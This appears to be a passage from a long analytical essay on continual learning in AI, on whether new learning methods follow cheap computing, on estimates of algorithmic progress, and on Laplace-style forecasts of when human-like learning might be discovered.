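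Replay doesn't require many old examples. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models of up to 10 billion parameters on one large collection of English text and then on another. By replaying a small share of the first collection and adjusting the size of the training steps, they matched the performance of models retrained on both collections. Replay is therefore practical for occasional updates with billions of tokens of new material, but it is harder to use for learning one thing from one conversation, because the developer has to keep the old data available and replay some of it every time.

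A developer who can't keep the old data can try to protect the parameters that matter most. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed adding a penalty to the loss for the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of parameter $i$ after training on the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. A larger $\lambda$ protects old knowledge more strongly. Parameters important to the old task become harder to change, while unimportant ones can still change freely.

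This method can fail in the small network, where both parameters matter equally to task A. If the penalty is about as strong as the pull of the new task, $w_1$ stops halfway, at 2, and $w_2$ stays at 1. The network then outputs 2 on task B instead of 3, and 3 on task A instead of 2. The penalty treats each parameter separately, so it doesn't reflect the fact that lowering $w_2$ would make up for raising $w_1$. A large network has many parameters that hardly matter to earlier tasks and can change to learn new ones, but each new task leaves fewer of them.

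Developers can train small add-ons alongside a model's frozen parameters. These add-ons don't overwrite one another, and each takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. But because they are separate, a skill in one can't easily build on a skill in another.

Google's researchers have tried something closer to the brain's mixture of fast and slow learning. Their Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The memory network's parameters change during use in response to unexpected input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this to several parts that update at different intervals. One part might change every few tokens, another every few thousand, and the slowest only rarely. When the fast parts overwrite something, a slower part may still hold it. The approach is promising because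 it doesn't need a store of old data, but the published experiments used networks of around a billion parameters, thousands of times smaller than the frontier models in Patel's estimate.

Sutton's group has worked mostly on a different failure, in which a network that trains for a long time can lose its ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a far simpler model. A method called continual backpropagation prevents this by repeatedly resetting a tiny fraction of the units that contribute least, which gives the network a supply of fresh ones.

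This is a problem for any system meant to learn for years, and the remedy is simple. But those experiments measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it remembered the old ones. So they don't support Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with such ideas, although it is sensible to store something new in units that contribute little.

### Models that write their own lessons

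Continual learning requires a system to turn new experience into useful training data as well as protect old knowledge. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in June 2025, the model reads a passage, writes out facts and implications that follow from it, and trains on that text. The researchers then test the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again, and use reinforcement learning to encourage the kinds of text that lead to better answers.

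The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47% after training on SEAL's text. That text was slightly more useful than text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Students who explain a chapter in their own words may benefit in a similar way. But as SEAL trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got steadily worse.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model edit its own parameters directly instead of training it, in an experiment described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The 27-billion-parameter model received its own parameters, 3,000 practice mathematics problems with graded answers, and a workspace for writing programs, with all training tools switched off. It could test an edited version of itself up to 20 times before deciding whether to submit the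 edit.

The model submitted three edits over eight sessions. The best raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, or about 32 more problems solved. Another raised accuracy by 4 points, and the third by half a point, which could have been chance. In a separate test, the researchers filled part of one layer with random numbers, and the model found the damage and repaired it well enough to recover most of its abilities. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

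It is remarkable that a model can do this, but the experiment provides little evidence about lasting learning. Each session started from the original parameters, so the gains didn't build on one another, and nobody taught the model a new subject. A few edits might only have corrected an existing fault, as happened in a related experiment at MIT. There, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to The Rio Times, Astra had stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly, and it could not improve another small model that rarely did so.

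### Notes, and sessions that never end

AI companies have so far relied mainly on saved notes and documents. These can't cause catastrophic forgetting because they leave the model's parameters unchanged, and people can read and correct them.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for noting the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. ARC Prize found these notes unusually precise, but the model scored 62.7% when it had to rely on them and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. The notes left out something important even in one short game, and they could leave out far more in a job that lasts months.

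One way around this is to keep everything. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 contest's best paper prize for giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with programs it wrote. The remaining difficulty is knowing what to search for. People often notice that a new customer is behaving like a previous one even when they weren't looking for a resemblance.

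Models still have trouble with longer tests. In a simulation run by Andon Labs, a model manages a vending-machine business for a year, dealing with suppliers and customers. thezvi quotes the company as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 struggled with memory and paid 40% more for its stock. The model also suspected throughout that it was being tested and took few financial risks, so memory is only part of the explanation.

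The simplest alternative is to make the session long enough that the model never has to carry what it learns into another one. Transformer puts the longest context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, at 1 to 2 million tokens. At the rate Patel assumes, 2,000 words an hour, an employee encounters about 2 million words (2.7 million tokens) in six months of eight-hour working days. By that measure, the longest windows are already nearly long enough to hold six months of work.

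But a working model fills its window much faster, because its own reasoning also takes up space. At 500,000 tokens per task, the figure Mechanize used for training attempts, a window of 2 million tokens holds four tasks. Vision takes up even more. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could fit about two hours of video into 2 million tokens, which a robot would use up in less than a morning.

The other obstacle is the computation and memory that long sessions require. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to store keys and values for those earlier tokens. In Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, these take up about half a megabyte per token, so 2 million tokens would need about a terabyte, more than the model's parameters take up. Newer designs store less, but one user's session could still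 take up memory that would otherwise serve many users.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks researchers overrate the problem, and that scaling up existing systems will give something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". That seems plausible for an office job that lasts a few months and consists mostly of text, given a somewhat longer context window and good notes. But a longer window looks inadequate for a career of several decades, or for a skill learned by watching and doing. A person doesn't review years of experience before every decision, because that experience has already changed how they think.

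In August 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Douglas did not define "satisfying" in the remark that Transformer quotes. If he meant that a model would keep updating its parameters in ordinary use without losing old skills, the prediction had not come true by early December 2026. In June, according to Patel, almost nothing from models' experience with users was being incorporated into their parameters. Douglas was closer to being right if he meant that models would be able to keep track of a long piece of work well enough to finish it.

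Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected, and there is better evidence for that prediction. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and that it beat most systems built for that purpose on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

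## Whether new methods have followed cheap computing

Moravec's account of AI between 1960 and 1990 covers a whole field, but the claim that new methods follow cheap computing is easier to test on individual methods. The test requires three dates for each method: when someone first described it, when one researcher could afford to try it at a useful size, and when it first worked well. If the claim is right, success should come soon after the method becomes affordable, however old the idea is.

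### Six methods and their dates

"Affordable" here means that one researcher could plausibly have had a suitable machine for the weeks or months a training run would take. The dates are estimates based on how much computation the successful version needed, and some could be wrong by several years.

| Method and task | Set out | Affordable | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, small networks | 1963 | 1960s on a shared laboratory computer, about 1985 on one's own | 1986 |
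| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1982 | About 1987 | 1989 |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 1982 | About 2010 | 2012 |
| LSTM, handwriting | 1997 | About 1998 | 2009 |
| LSTM, translation | 1997 | About 2013 | 2014 |
| Q-learning, Atari games | 1989 | About 2010 | 2013 |
| Diffusion model, small images | 2015 | About 2015 | 2020 |
| Transformer, translation | 2017 | About 2012 | 2017 |

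Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how to adjust each parameter during training. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the method's invention to 1963 and lists two later reinventions. The paper that made it popular, by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, came out in 1986. In one of its examples, a network with fewer than 1,000 connections learned the relationships in two family trees by going through 100 facts 1,500 times. At about six operations per connection per fact, that is under a billion operations. Even at ten instructions per operation, a computer running a million instructions per second could have done it in three hours. Laboratories had such computers in the 1960s, but they cost millions of dollars and many people shared them. Researchers had to wait until the 1980s for one they could experiment on freely.

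Around 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima designed early convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. The training took three days on a Sun workstation that ran about 10 million instructions per second.

Recognizing photographs took far more computing. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards of a model that went on sale in 2010 for about $500 each. If the cards ran at a third of their top speed, they did roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The same work would have taken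 LeCun's workstation about 1,600 years and one of Moravec's 500-MIPS computers from 1998 about 32 years.

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and learns what to remember and what to discard. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019) traces many of the ideas behind modern AI to a single year of work in his Munich laboratory, in 1990 and 1991. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google used LSTM for translation, and training took ten days on a machine with eight graphics cards. LSTM seems to be another idea that needed better hardware before it could be used this way.

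But computers in 1998 already seem to have been fast enough for LSTM's first clear success, winning handwriting contests in 2009. A network of that kind had about 100,000 parameters and trained on a few thousand lines of writing, which took something like 10¹⁴ operations. A 500-MIPS computer could have done that in two or three days. Researchers lacked a way to train the network without first marking where each letter began, until Alex Graves and colleagues introduced one in 2006.

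Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro used a related method to train a network to play backgammon at nearly expert level. A computer of the time could handle this because about 200 numbers can describe a backgammon position. Learning from the pixels of an Atari screen takes a much bigger network. DeepMind first did this in 2013, and the 2015 version of its program, DQN, trained for about eight days per game on one graphics card. A 2010 card would have taken about three weeks.

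Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to a picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015, but the pictures were poor. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and two colleagues at Berkeley produced excellent ones, partly by training the network to predict the noise. Their training run on small images took under 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight data-centre graphics cards. A good gaming card from 2015 could have done it in one to five weeks, so during those five years researchers lacked the right method rather than the computing power.

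The transformer's timing is the most surprising, because the two gaming cards that Krizhevsky used in 2012 could have trained the smaller version in about five weeks. Its inventors at Google used one machine with eight graphics cards, and reported that training this version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The research would have taken longer on the two cards. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the two cards would have needed more than a year to do. Several of the transformer's components, including attention for translation, were also not invented until 2014 or later.

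A lack of computing held back convolutional networks for photographs, LSTM for translation and Q-learning for Atari. The ideas were 17 to 30 years old when they succeeded, and each succeeded within about three years of the necessary computing becoming affordable. The digit-reading network, diffusion models and the transformer appeared within about five years of when there was enough computing for them. LSTM for handwriting took about ten years. Backpropagation took more than twenty years if a shared laboratory computer counts, and hardly any time if it doesn't.

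This supports the claim fairly well, but the strongest cases are the least relevant. Convolutional networks, LSTM and Q-learning were published long before anyone could use them properly. Their history is encouraging if the missing learning method is also in an old paper, as Branwen's view of the literature would allow. If nobody has thought of it yet, the transformer is a better comparison, because people had the computing before they had the idea.

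### Ideas that old computers could have run

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, measured how far ideas can lag behind computers by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and then improving it with techniques from the following 33 years. The original training images appear to be lost, so he used 7,291 digits from a later collection, shrunk to the same size. Training took three days in 1989 and 90 seconds on his laptop. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits.

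He then changed how the program measured errors and adjusted parameters, and shifted the training images by a pixel in random directions. He also used dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The number of misread digits fell to 32. The network was no bigger, but training took about four times as long, so LeCun's workstation would have needed nearly 12 days instead of three. Researchers in 1989 could easily have waited that long, but dropout did not appear until 2012.

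Karpathy's result is the clearest evidence that useful ideas can arrive decades after computers could run them. But he knew which techniques to try because researchers had already tested them, and many worse ones, on much faster machines. His result therefore doesn't show that anyone could have found these techniques in 1989. The improvements also ran out quickly, and after several more attempts brought little, he concluded that going much further would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

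Chess programs show a similar pattern. Paul Christiano commissioned a comparison between Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, from 2016. The newer program could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power that the winner used. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of 50 equals about 11 years of hardware progress, so the ideas in Stockfish could have produced a program as strong as the 1995 champion on the computers of 1984. Better hardware mattered more at that level of play, with a gain of well over a thousandfold, but no affordable amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2016.

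Researchers have run the same kind of test on programs that engineers use to check chip designs. These programs look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which programs from 2019, running on computers from about 1999, solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s did on computers from 2019. Twenty years of new methods therefore improved results about as much as better hardware did over the same period, and those methods could have run on the old computers from the start.

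Some neglected improvements are trivial. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a widely used programming library that counted how often pairs of French and English words appeared in matching sentences. It checked every possible pair against every sentence, though the vast majority of pairs never occurred together. Reordering the loops cut the work by a factor of about nine million. If mistakes like that survive in popular software, researchers probably don't quickly find everything their computers make possible. But most of these improvements make a known calculation faster or more accurate, and a new way of learning may be harder or easier to overlook.

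### Whether the data came last

The availability of data, rather than cheap computing, may explain when AI's big successes came. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that a lack of the right data had mostly held them back. He compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main data set in six cases.

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of data set |
|---|---|---|
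| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Near-human image classification, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| Human-level play on 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

In the breakthroughs Wissner-Gross examined, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the data sets less than three. He suggests that the algorithms for many future breakthroughs are already in the literature, and that building better data sets might bring those breakthroughs about much sooner.

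This comparison leaves out the computers, which were also new. Krizhevsky's graphics cards had been on sale for less than two years when he won the ImageNet contest, and the contest's images had been available for about as long. When new hardware and new data arrive together, we can't tell from their ages which one had been holding back progress. Some of the data sets are also doubtful examples. Deep Blue owed more to examining 200 million positions a second than to its library of grandmaster games. The Atari "data set" was software that let a program play games from the 1970s and 1980s.

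Changing one ingredient at a time is more informative. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used a gaming graphics card to train a plain network by ordinary backpropagation on a collection of digits that was already 12 years old, and they set a record. The only new ingredient was the card, since the computer made their extra training images by distorting the old ones. Karpathy instead increased the data for the 1989 network. Giving it seven times as many digits, with no new techniques, reduced its errors from 82 to 54. The new techniques alone reduced them to 32, and both together reduced them to 24.

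For language models, better data seems to have mattered more than new methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building models and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. By 2025, better text had reduced the computing needed to reach a given score on ten easy tests by a factor of 12, and better recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Beren Millidge had already argued from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data.

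Patel and Han point out that carefully selecting text probably helps small models most, because they have little room to store anything useless. They also think the newer recipes were mainly valuable for making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. So their two factors may not hold for frontier models.

A lack of data may have delayed the discovery of human-like learning methods. Since such methods learn from little data, the missing piece would have been the right kind of data, such as video from cameras on children's heads, or a good test of fast learning, rather than a bigger data set. Researchers now have both, so if data was the obstacle, it has largely gone.

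### Ideas that suit the hardware

Hooker's explanation depends on the type of computer as well as its speed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" to mean that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good or better.

Her main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions one after another and had to fetch the numbers from memory through a single narrow channel, so they spent much of their time waiting. Researchers knew by the early 1980s that they needed machines that did many calculations at once. Companies built some, but most suited the logic-based AI of the time, and there were too few customers to pay for the next version. Video games then created a huge market for graphics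 chips, which also do many calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in neural networks. Hooker, though, thinks neural networks benefited partly by luck. An idea that needs a different type of machine may not get one, because designing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that make other networks fast. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about chips built for transformers, which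 could hold back language models that work by diffusion.

If human-like learning needs sparse activity, or parameters that change with every experience, a graphics card that can do 100 trillion operations a second might manage only a small fraction of that on the right method. Forecasts based on graphics cards that use Moravec's or Byrnes's figures would then give too early a date for when one researcher could afford to try it. The hardware lottery would also help to explain why nobody has found the method, but this is hard to test because nobody can repeat the research of the 1990s with different chips.

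### How much language models owe to new ideas

Language models offer more measurements than any of these histories. Ho and colleagues collected results from more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that compounds to a factor of about 22,000. The computing developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth.

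In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the discoveries behind the factor of 22,000 by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, alone and in combination. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 because some of the improvements have overlapping effects.

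The rest seems to come from changes that help more as models grow. The transformer is the largest. It needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is where the long-run trend for notable models stood in 2023:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

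The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with an early transformer, the 3.7 from a better balance between network size and the amount of text, and the 2.6 from everything else they considered. The exact product is 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of it.

A chart can show efficiency rising smoothly for years after a single discovery, even without new ideas, because computers keep growing and each larger model gains more from that discovery. This weakens the 22,000 figure as evidence that researchers constantly find major new methods.

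The weak point is the extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, has since written in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the argument extrapolates results across five orders of magnitude of computing. He still finds it fairly persuasive, and thinks his own estimate mixed up new algorithms with better data and larger scale. Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls, and forecasts a drop by a factor of about 20 in the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. But matching an existing model is easier than improving on the best one, partly because the model catching up can train on the leading model's answers.

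In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers a small model that Karpathy built to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and Karpathy's model cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes says he is guessing when he splits this into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better training text.

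Several commenters thought he had set the figure too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a new rule for adjusting parameters that may be worth a factor of two by itself. Hans Gundlach replied that their study stopped in 2023 and that these later techniques matter. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks should count too, since it let models do things no earlier model of any size could. That seems right, because such training is probably the biggest change in how language models learn since 2018, and a measure based on predicting text does not capture it.

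Byrnes cares about this because of an older argument over whether researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. Christiano claimed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match the AI of 2017 in about three years. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports Christiano's claim. For example, the mistake about balancing network size against text made little difference until models became very large, and researchers corrected it soon after it began to matter.

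That would support the claim about cheap computing, but only for improvements to an approach people already use. Byrnes explicitly allows that an entirely different approach could be hard to find, and the missing learning method would be such an approach.

### What one researcher could still find

Barnett examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into the paper that introduced each one. About half of the papers used no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which rent for about $24 an hour at the price Karpathy paid. One of the 36, a small change to the transformer's layers called SwiGLU, came from a paper Noam Shazeer wrote alone, though he worked at Google and could use its computers.

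Developing new methods on a small budget is getting harder. The computing behind a typical innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.3, so the cost nearly doubled every year. An RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, can do about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a month at full speed in ordinary arithmetic. The experiments for the transformer would easily fit within that limit. Of the innovations on Barnett's list from 2022 onwards, none that involved significant calculation would fit, and the others needed large clusters of chips. Only 7 of the 36 innovations on the list came from universities.

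Researchers may have used more computing than they needed. Barnett expects that people with less computing would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. But his figures cover only the experiments that made it into the final papers. If there were ten failures for each success, the research used far more computing than his figures show.

A more serious worry is that small experiments might be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods that help mainly at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes, more hopefully, that more computing makes such methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would soon notice.

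Whether someone with one graphics card would have noticed the transformer's advantage depends on the task. On text, the 7.9-fold advantage appears in models so small that an RTX 5090 could train both in a few minutes. But when Karpathy tried a tiny transformer on the 1989 digits, it did worse than the convolutional network, and anyone testing it on that problem would reasonably have given up. The better balance between network size and amount of text would have been even harder to find. By Forethought's reading, it makes almost no difference below 10²⁰ operations. The study that established it used about 10²³, which would take an RTX 5090 more than 30 years.

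A method for learning from little data should be easier to test than either of these, because the tests need little data. Contests such as Slowrun already attract people on small budgets. Florian Dorner found in 2021, in work cited by Ho and colleagues, that the practice game-playing programs need to reach a given score had been halving every 5 to 18 months. That fits the later history of the Atari games, where EfficientZero V2 in 2024 used a five-hundredth of the practice that DQN had in 2015, or about one halving a year. These gains did not require a frontier company's computers, but they came from many refinements, and EfficientZero V2 still falls short of people at Frostbite.

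A researcher working alone could therefore find such a method if its benefits are measurable on a small problem. If the method works only in a network that has already learned a great deal about the world, as an adult has, the researcher would need to start from someone else's pretrained model or rent a lot of chips.

### The method that can't be on the list

All these histories include only methods that people have found, which makes them flawed evidence about a method that is still undiscovered. Adding more examples would not fix this.

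Suppose computing became cheap enough for ten new methods in 2010. Five are easy and are found within a few years. The other five are hard and take 50 years to find on average. By 2026, people would have found all the easy ones and one or two of the hard ones. A historian who looked only at the known methods would conclude that about four in five are found soon after computing becomes cheap enough, when the true figure is one in two. Early in the AIDS epidemic, doctors underestimated the incubation period for the same reason. The patients who had already fallen ill were mostly those with short incubation periods.

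Lists of successes also leave out ideas that got all the computing they needed and still didn't work. Historians look for the origins of methods that became famous, and they nearly always find an early paper with a similar idea. A method nobody has thought of yet may have no such paper, so these histories can exaggerate how often good ideas exist well before the hardware.

One way to avoid this is to start with a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew which would be solved. The results are then mixed. AI systems have mostly mastered the first ARC puzzles, which Chollet published in 2019, although developers' large reasoning models contributed as much to this as clever methods on small machines. No program yet learns the video game Frostbite as quickly as a person does, which Lake and colleagues set as a goal in 2016.

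Catastrophic forgetting is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that new methods follow cheap computing. Researchers have known about it for more than 35 years. Any personal computer since then could have run the original experiments thousands of times over, and a solution would have been valuable for most of that period. Replaying old examples helps, but no method yet lets a network keep learning for years without either storing its old data or gradually losing old skills. Perhaps too few people tried, or perhaps the solution only works in large networks. If neither is true, a method has gone undiscovered for decades after computing became cheap enough to look for it, and a list of discoveries would not include it.

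Even allowing for this, the record strongly supports one part of the claim, that a method rarely succeeds before the computing for it is affordable. It reasonably supports another, that a published idea tends to succeed within a few years once the computing arrives. It provides much less evidence about ideas that nobody has had. The transformer took about five years to appear after a single researcher could have trained it, and backpropagation may have taken more than twenty. These cases are too few and vary too much to establish an average or a general rule.

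The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the belief that computing has been sufficient since about 2009, when well-equipped laboratories could match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. If new methods typically appear within five years of the necessary computing becoming affordable, a method for human-like learning should have appeared by about 2014. It didn't, so either those machines were inadequate or this method is harder to find than the ones on the list.

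## How long the discovery may take

The histories of earlier methods don't give forecasters an average wait for an idea that nobody has had, but forecasters can use how long people have looked for human-like learning without finding it. A search that has failed for 70 years is less likely to succeed next year than one that has failed for four, and a simple formula estimates how much less likely. The estimate depends on when the search began, which is hard to decide.

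### Counting years of failure

The formula comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that each year has the same chance $p$ of producing the discovery. Nobody knows $p$, so start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that $t$ years pass without a discovery is then the average of $(1-p)^t$ over all those values, which is $1/(t+1)$. For $t+n$ years it is $1/(t+n+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a search that has failed for $t$ years will fail for $n$ more. The chance of success is whatever remains:

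$$1-\frac{t+1}{t+n+1}=\frac{n}{t+n+1}$$

| When the clock starts | Years of failure | Chance in next 5 years | Next 10 | Next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name | 70 | 7% | 12% | 22% |
| 1989, around when researchers first described catastrophic forgetting | 37 | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 2009, when a well-equipped laboratory could match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed | 17 | 22% | 36% | 53% |
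| 2022, when one researcher roughly could | 4 | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The last date is approximate. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022 did about 83 trillion operations a second, a little short of Moravec's 100 trillion, and cost $1,599.

The choice of start date depends on what one thinks has held the search back. Counting from 1956 makes sense if the obstacle is the idea itself, so that a year of thought in 1960 was as useful as a year of thought now. If the obstacle was the price of processing speed, and hardly anyone could search properly before 2022, it makes sense to count from then. Someone who thinks memory matters as much as speed could say that counting shouldn't have started yet for individual researchers, since a gaming card has far less memory than Moravec thought necessary. Scott Alexander's estimate of 25% for the next five years also matches a particular start date. Without the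 1 in the denominator, the formula gives exactly 25% when counting from 15 years ago, near the beginning of deep learning's rise.

The high figures for 2022 depend more on the starting assumption than on the evidence. Before any time has passed, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped for a significant advance in a single summer, so they might have accepted those odds, but they would have been wrong. A more cautious version of the rule replaces the 1 with a larger number, such as 9, which lowers the first-year chance to 10%. The ten-year figure then falls from 67% to 43% on the 2022 clock, but only from 12% to 11% on the 1956 clock, because the starting assumption matters much less after 70 years of evidence than after four.

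Tom Davidson applied rules of this kind to AGI in a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He counted from 1956 and assumed that the chance of success in the first year was well below 10%. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

Someone unsure which clock is right can combine their chances for the next ten years, 12% from the 1956 clock and 67% from the 2022 clock, but should give the first more weight because nobody made the discovery between 2022 and 2026. The chance of that was 94% on the 1956 clock and only 20% on the 2022 clock. If the two clocks had equal weight in 2022, the earlier one should now have nearly five times the weight of the later one, which makes the combined chance 22%. Using the cautious version for the later clock raises it to about 26%.

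All these figures assume that there is a discovery to make. The brain proves that some method exists, but people might never find a usable version of it. Or the gap might close gradually, through the combining and scaling up that Knoche expects, without any single discovery. Suppose someone in 2022 put the chance of one or the other at 20%. Four years without a discovery are to be expected if there is none to make, but unlikely on the 2022 clock if there is one. That person should therefore lower the chance that there is a discovery to make from 80% to 44%, and the ten-year figure from 67% to 30%.

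The rule also needs a clear test of success. If a description in a paper counts, somebody may have already made the discovery, just as researchers had invented backpropagation long before 1986. The figures are easier to interpret if "discovery" means a working system that other researchers can copy.

### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year of searching today should count for more. One can allow for this by replacing years with the total effort spent on the search so far. Under a simple prior, the chance of continued failure is the old total divided by the new one:

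$$P(\text{still no discovery}) = \frac{E_{\text{old}}}{E_{\text{new}}}$$

This is Laplace's rule with effort divided into such small units that the added 1 becomes negligible. If total effort grows by a quarter, the chance of success is 20%. If it doubles, the chance is 50%, and if it quadruples, 75%. If effort had been the same every year since 1956, another ten years at that rate would raise the total from 70 to 80 years' worth and give a 12.5% chance, almost the same as counting years gives.

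But effort has not been constant. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) counted about 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, which is growth of about 9% a year. If effort has long grown at that rate, the total effort so far grows at the same rate and doubles every eight years. In ten years the total would be 2.37 times as large, which gives a 58% chance of success by then.

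Most of those publications have nothing to do with learning from little data. Because the formula uses only the ratio of the totals, this affects the estimate only if the relevant share is changing, but then the effect can be large. Sutskever thinks scaling drew researchers away from other ideas, and investors have only recently put large sums into companies that look for more efficient learning. If all the relevant work so far amounts to two years of work at the present rate, there is a 50% chance of success in the next two years. But if neuroscientists' decades of work on the cortex also count, it will take much longer to double the total and reach a 50% chance.

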